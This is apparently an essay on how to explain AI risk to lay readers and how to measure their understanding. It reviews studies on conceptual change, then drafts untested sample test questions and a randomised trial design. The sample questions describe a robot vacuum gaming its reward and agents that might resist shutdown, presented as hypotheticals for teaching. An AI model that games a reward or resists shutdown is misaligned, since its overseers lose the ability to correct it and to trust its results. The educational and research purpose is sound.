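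Costello and his colleagues measured belief, not understanding. A participant could drop the theory about the steel because the AI seemed well informed, yet be unable to explain a week later what heat does to a girder. Conversation should be a good way to teach understanding, because a good tutor can ask a question, hear the misconception in the answer and ask another. But an instruction to change someone's mind doesn't require a chatbot to check whether that person can make the argument themselves.

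### Training a small model

Students can also watch the process they misunderstand. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (Pope and Tedre, 2026) describes a tool that trains a very small language model in a web browser. A student picks some text, such as children's stories or Shakespeare, and starts the training. At first the model produces random letters. Within a few minutes it produces words and then something like sentences, though nobody has written any rules of spelling or grammar.

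First-year computing students at a Finnish university used the tool for homework, before their course had covered machine learning. Before and after the homework, 162 of them wrote why they thought language models sometimes produce wrong or strange text. Misconceptions, such as the idea that the model had searched the web badly or mistranslated from English into Finnish, fell from 37 mentions to 10. Mentions of the training data rose from 20 to 62.

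This is the only one of these studies that deals with how AI systems work, and it directly addresses the idea that somebody writes their answers. The students had to explain something in their own words, which is a better test than ticking a box. But there was no comparison group, so a lecture or a good article might have worked as well. The second test came at the end of the same one-week sequence, and Pope and Tedre didn't report a later one. Even after the activity, more than 60% of the students did not mention training data.

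Some of the new answers may also contain a new mistake. Students often wrote that the training data had been too small or the training too short. This was true of the model on their laptop, and they could see it in the tool, which shows whether the chosen text is long enough. But it's a poor explanation of why a leading chatbot, trained on a vast amount of text, invents a quotation. A student could come away thinking that more data would fix everything, which would make misalignment harder to understand. The activity shows very well that behaviour can come from training without anyone writing it down, but not how a system could end up with a goal nobody intended, because the little model only continues a piece of text.

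### How the methods compare

The table leaves out bridging analogies because Clement's lessons combined them with several other things. "Longest delay" means the longest gap between the lesson and a test of its effects.

| Method | What changed | Longest delay | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic explanation | Large gains in knowledge; small and inconsistent gains in acceptance | 34 days in a classroom; six weeks in Rotman and colleagues' study, but only through correlations | Good for knowledge soon after the lesson, weak for later knowledge and for acceptance |
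| Estimating figures before seeing them | Small gains in acceptance, or losses if the figures mislead; better memory for an explanation | 34 days for memory, nine days for acceptance | Weak: small samples, mostly from one research group |
| Refutation text | Moderate gains in accurate beliefs; no clear effect on attitudes | More than a month, in two comparisons | Strong for the average effect, mixed on how long it lasts |
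| Asking people to explain | Lower ratings of their own understanding; more moderate opinions in 2013 but not in later replications | None | Good for the ratings, poor for the opinions |
| Tailored dialogue with an AI | About 20% less belief in a conspiracy theory | Two months | Strong for belief; nobody tested understanding |
| Training a small language model | Mentions of misconceptions fell from 37 to 10 | None beyond the one-week activity | Weak: one study without a comparison group |

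## How could AI risk be explained so that understanding can be tested?

Physics teachers have long known that a student can pass an exam by putting numbers into the right formula and still believe that a moving object needs something to keep pushing it. *Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) presents a multiple-choice test that detects such beliefs by using common misconceptions as the wrong answers.

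In one question, a heavy truck hits a small car. The two push on each other with equal force, and the car comes off worse because the same force changes a lighter object's speed more. Many students say that the truck pushes harder because it is bigger. Others say that the car doesn't push at all and is only in the way. The teacher learns from each wrong answer which idea the student is probably using.

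Hestenes and colleagues report that most physics professors at first thought the questions were too trivial to be informative, and were then shocked by their own students' results. Ordinary high school classes in Arizona averaged 27% before their physics course, little better than the 20% expected from guessing, and only 48% after it.

### How researchers build these tests

Researchers call a test like this a concept inventory. *Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories* (2014) describes the usual steps for developing one. Researchers first collect people's ideas through interviews or written answers, then turn the most common mistakes into answer options, in people's own words where possible. They try the questions on a new group and interview some of its members to check that those who choose the right answer do so for the right reason. After revising the questions with help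 from students and experts, they give the test to large numbers of people.

The wrong answers are the hardest part of the test to write. An expert should reject them easily, but someone who understands the subject poorly should find at least one of them attractive. According to *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity* (2020), the first two or three good wrong answers are usually easy to write, and the main difficulty is finding one more.

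Anderson, Fisher and Norman (2002), in *Development and Evaluation of the Conceptual Inventory of Natural Selection*, followed a similar process to write 20 questions, two for each of ten ideas. They based the questions on real animals, such as the finches of the Galapagos Islands. Five biology professors took an early version and all chose the intended answers. The researchers had hoped to ask for an answer and then a reason, but gave this up because each reason they wrote fit only one of the answers. They also dropped a set of questions about blind cave salamanders because the salamanders are born with sight, which was hard to explain clearly in the space available.

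### What goes wrong

Swackhamer interviewed 20 students about their answers to the physics questions and found that they fairly often chose the right answer for a wrong reason. Hestenes and colleagues therefore advise teachers to treat any score below about 80% as an upper limit on a student's understanding. Scores can also understate what students know. Anderson and colleagues interviewed seven students and found that high scorers explained natural selection well, but some low scorers also explained it fairly well. Unfamiliar words and long questions may have confused them on the test.

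Some questions also do little to separate people who understand from people who don't. In *Measuring Knowledge of Natural Selection*, Nehm and Schonfeld (2008) gave the natural selection test to 100 biology students and compared the top-scoring half with the bottom half. On one question, 76% of the top half and 22% of the bottom half were right, a difference of 0.54. On another, 98% and 80% were right, a difference of 0.18. The researchers wanted a difference of at least 0.30, and 8 of the 20 questions fell short. Pairs of questions about the same idea weren't always equally hard. For example, 83% of students correctly answered one question about limited natural resources, and 58% correctly answered the other.

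A more serious problem is that the test's results on misconceptions differed from the students' own written answers, which agreed with interviews of 18 of the students. Someone who has never thought that animals change on purpose may tick that option because it sounds sensible, as diSessa's theory would lead us to expect. Nehm and Schonfeld recommend using multiple-choice questions to find out which correct ideas students have, and written answers to find their misconceptions. A test about AI should include both.

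Men average about 10% higher than women on the Force Concept Inventory. PhysPort's *Force Concept Inventory (FCI)*, a guide for teachers, lists studies of this gap and of possible racial and ethnic bias. A gap is a good reason to examine each question, though it doesn't prove that a question is unfair, since the groups may have had different teaching.

### What AI literacy tests cover

Designers of AI literacy tests mostly want to measure whether people can use AI sensibly. *GLAT* (2024) lists all 25 draft questions of one such test, and none is about how goals arise in training or why a system might resist shutdown. The closest is about why "model alignment" matters. Only 30% of test-takers got it right, and the researchers dropped it because it didn't distinguish high scorers from low scorers well enough. The answer options included making AI reflect human values and making AI responses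 match users' requests, and a well-informed person could defend either.

More recent tests cover similar topics. For *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), Markus, Carolus and Wienrich collected 282 questions from older tests and online courses, reduced them to 107, tried these on 514 people in Germany and kept 51. The questions fall into six areas: understanding AI, applying it, detecting it, creating it, ethics and generative AI. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (2026) describes a 25-question test for teachers that covers four similar areas. None of these areas is specifically about goals or shutdown, although Markus and colleagues count safety as part of ethics, so a question about either could belong there. But neither test seems designed around the loss-of-control argument.

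Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, tested small groups of US Navy trainees and had to discard an older question whose answer was that people understand irony better than AI does. A question about what AI can't do may be out of date within a year, so a lasting test should focus on reasoning. The general tests they used showed no improvement after training. A quiz about realistic situations, such as a model trained on vague repair reports, better predicted how people performed on other AI tasks, though with only 13 trainees and five other people, this is weak evidence.

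Jargon also makes understanding hard to test. *The Benefits and Challenges of a Quantum Computing Concept Inventory* (2025) reports that students can't follow the wording of many newer tests until they have taken the course, so the tests can't measure what the course taught them. A test on AI risk that used the term "instrumental convergence" would have the same problem with most readers.

### An explanation to test

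The table contains an illustrative explanation of about 150 words for people who share Dennis's misconception. Nobody has tested whether it works.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| The misconception | Many people think that an AI does only what somebody programmed it to do. |
| The refutation | This is true of a pocket calculator, but not of a modern chatbot. |
| The mechanism | Programmers write the code that runs the training. The model attempts a task, and the code scores the result and adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to improve the score. After many rounds, those numbers produce behaviour that nobody wrote down. |
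| A bridging example | A spam filter learns from emails that people have marked as junk. If most of them contained exclamation marks, it may block a cheerful note from your sister, although nobody gave it a rule about exclamation marks. |
| The limits of the claim | This doesn't show that AI is dangerous. Developers choose the training, test the results and correct many mistakes. They also write some rules by hand, such as filters that block certain words. Experts disagree about how many serious mistakes they would miss. |

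The bridging example is a spam filter because hardly anyone thinks a spam filter is alive. A dog that learns the wrong trick would be more memorable, but it might push Dennis towards Gail's idea that a dangerous AI must be a kind of person. The limits are there partly for Owen, since he could read the whole passage without objecting to anything.

The passage deals with only one misconception. Someone who learned it perfectly still wouldn't know why a system might have a reason to avoid shutdown. A full explanation would need a similar passage for each difficult step and might be 700 words long.

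### Three sample questions

These questions are also untested. Each looks for a different one of the four signs of understanding.

In a new case, a company trains a robot vacuum cleaner using a program that awards points whenever the robot's sensor detects no dust. After training, the robot often parks with its sensor pressed against a table leg, where it detects no dust. What is the most likely explanation?

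| Answer | What choosing it suggests |
|---|---|
| A programmer accidentally wrote an instruction to go to table legs. | The person thinks that people write an AI's behaviour line by line. |
| Training strengthened whatever earned points, and parking there earned points. | The person understands how the behaviour arose. |
| The robot got bored with cleaning. | The person thinks of the robot as a human being. |
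| The training was too short, and more of the same would have cured it. | The person thinks that more training fixes everything. |

Pope and Tedre's students suggested the last of these wrong answers.

**This question tests inference.** Some researchers argue that many AI agents would have a reason to stop people from switching them off. According to that argument, which of these agents would have the least reason to prevent a shutdown at noon?

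| Answer | What choosing it suggests |
|---|---|
| An agent with no feelings that has to finish a report by six o'clock | The person thinks that only something with feelings could have a reason to stay on. |
| An agent that has to find a hospital a cheaper supplier by this evening | The person thinks that a harmless goal removes the reason. |
| An agent whose only job is to send an email at nine in the morning | The person sees that a shutdown matters only if it interrupts the job. |
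| An agent that has to translate a novel by midnight and has no instructions about its off switch | The person thinks that somebody would have to program the resistance. |

Ruth and Owen should both choose the email, because they agree about what the argument implies. The wording follows *Samples questions for the Conceptual Inventory of Natural Selection*, whose instructions are to answer as an evolutionary biologist would, so a student who rejects evolution can still get full marks.

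In two or three sentences, what is the strongest objection you know to the argument in the previous question, and which step does it attack? You don't have to agree with the objection.

A marker could give one point for an objection that an informed critic would recognise and another for naming the step in the argument that it challenges. An answer would earn both points for objecting that an agent with a reason to stay switched on may not act on that reason, because training may also have made it care about following instructions. "Computers can't hate people" would earn neither, because the argument doesn't involve computers hating people.

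Markers shouldn't reward vocabulary. Some of Pope and Tedre's students explained a chatbot's false statements by saying it had hallucinated, which names the problem but not its cause. Two people should mark each answer separately. When Nehm and Schonfeld did this with essays about evolution, the two markers' counts of correct ideas correlated at 0.77 and 0.78, which is good but leaves some room for judgement.

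### A trial

Researchers could randomly assign people to four groups and give three of them texts of equal length.

| What the group reads | Why include it |
|---|---|
| The full explanation | To see what it teaches |
| A standard persuasive essay about AI risk | To see whether explaining teaches more than trying to convince |
| A placebo argument, like AI Impacts' text about music | To see how people respond to something that merely looks like an argument |
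| Nothing | To see what people already know, and what they pick up from the news |

Participants would first say how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and then take the test of understanding, because thinking about the test questions might change their opinions. The researchers would report the two scores separately. The people marking the written answers should not know which text a participant had read or what that participant believed.

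Everyone would answer new questions of the same kind two months later. Because two questions about the same idea can differ in difficulty, half of each group should get version A first and the other half version B. The later test could also include timed true-or-false statements like those of Shtulman and Harrington. They wrote sets of statements with almost identical wording, for example that heat increases an object's temperature, weight, size or colour. A similar set about AI might show whether the old idea still slows people down when they answer correctly.

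The number of people needed depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose that readers of the explanation really do score 0.3 standard deviations higher than readers of the essay, so that a randomly chosen person from the first group would do better about 58% of the time. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this (80% power), and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The standard formula uses 1.96 for the false alarm rate and 0.84 for the power:

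people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3² = 15.68 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 175

If 30% of participants drop out before the second test, each group has to start with 250 people (175 ÷ 0.7) to end with 175, so four groups would need 1,000.

| True difference, in standard deviations | People needed in each group | To allow for 30% dropping out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 90 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 250 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 560 |
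| 0.1 | 1,568 | 2,240 |

With 250 people in each group, the trial could detect a moderate gain in understanding but would probably miss a small change in acceptance. In studies of climate explanations, acceptance changed much less than knowledge did. If the trial detected no change in acceptance, the researchers could rule out a large effect of the explanation on belief, but not a small one.

The calculation also covers only one comparison. Researchers who compare the explanation with each of the other three groups have three chances of a false positive. A simple correction raises the number of participants needed from 250 to about 333 per group. Naming the most important comparison in advance would require fewer participants.

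Even if researchers recruit extra participants, dropouts can still bias the results. If worried people are more likely to return after reading the essay, the essay group will look more worried two months later even if nobody has changed their mind. Researchers should compare the first answers of those who returned with those of people who didn't.

### Could the test smuggle in its conclusion?

Owen might suspect that a test like this counts disbelief as ignorance. He would have some reason to, since two of the questions in Bryson Gillette's survey favoured people who already feared AI.

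The inventories for physics and biology mostly avoid this problem because experts agree on the answers. AI researchers probably wouldn't agree on whether advanced systems will resist shutdown, so a fair test can't treat either view as correct. They could agree on what the argument implies about the agent that sends an email, or on why the vacuum cleaner parks by the table leg. A question probably measures opinion if informed people on both sides can't agree on its answer.

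The best safeguard is to have critics write about half of the questions and approve all of them. The researchers should then try the test on well-informed people from both sides and compare believers and sceptics who have the same total score. If 70% of the believers and 68% of the sceptics get a question right, the gap is little cause for concern. If 80% of the believers but only 50% of the sceptics get it right, the question may reward belief rather than understanding, and the researchers should rewrite it or drop it.

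A test can be unfair even if each question is fair. For example, a test with twenty questions about how training goes wrong and none about how developers find and fix mistakes would favour people who had read only one side. Critics should therefore also help choose the topics. They might want a question on Thorstad's point that power can be useful to an agent without the agent seeking it, and Ruth should be able to answer that question as easily as Owen.

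A critic with a veto could block a good question just because it makes the argument look sensible. The researchers could require a written reason for each rejection and publish the rejected questions, so that readers can judge whether the objections were fair.

The explanation needs the same scrutiny as the questions, because even a careful account can make an argument seem stronger just by spending several hundred words on it. Researchers could add a fifth group, of another 250 people, who read an explanation by critics that sets out the same argument and where they think it fails. If both explanations taught people equally well but moved their opinions in opposite directions, the difference would show how much readers' acceptance of the argument depends on who explains it.
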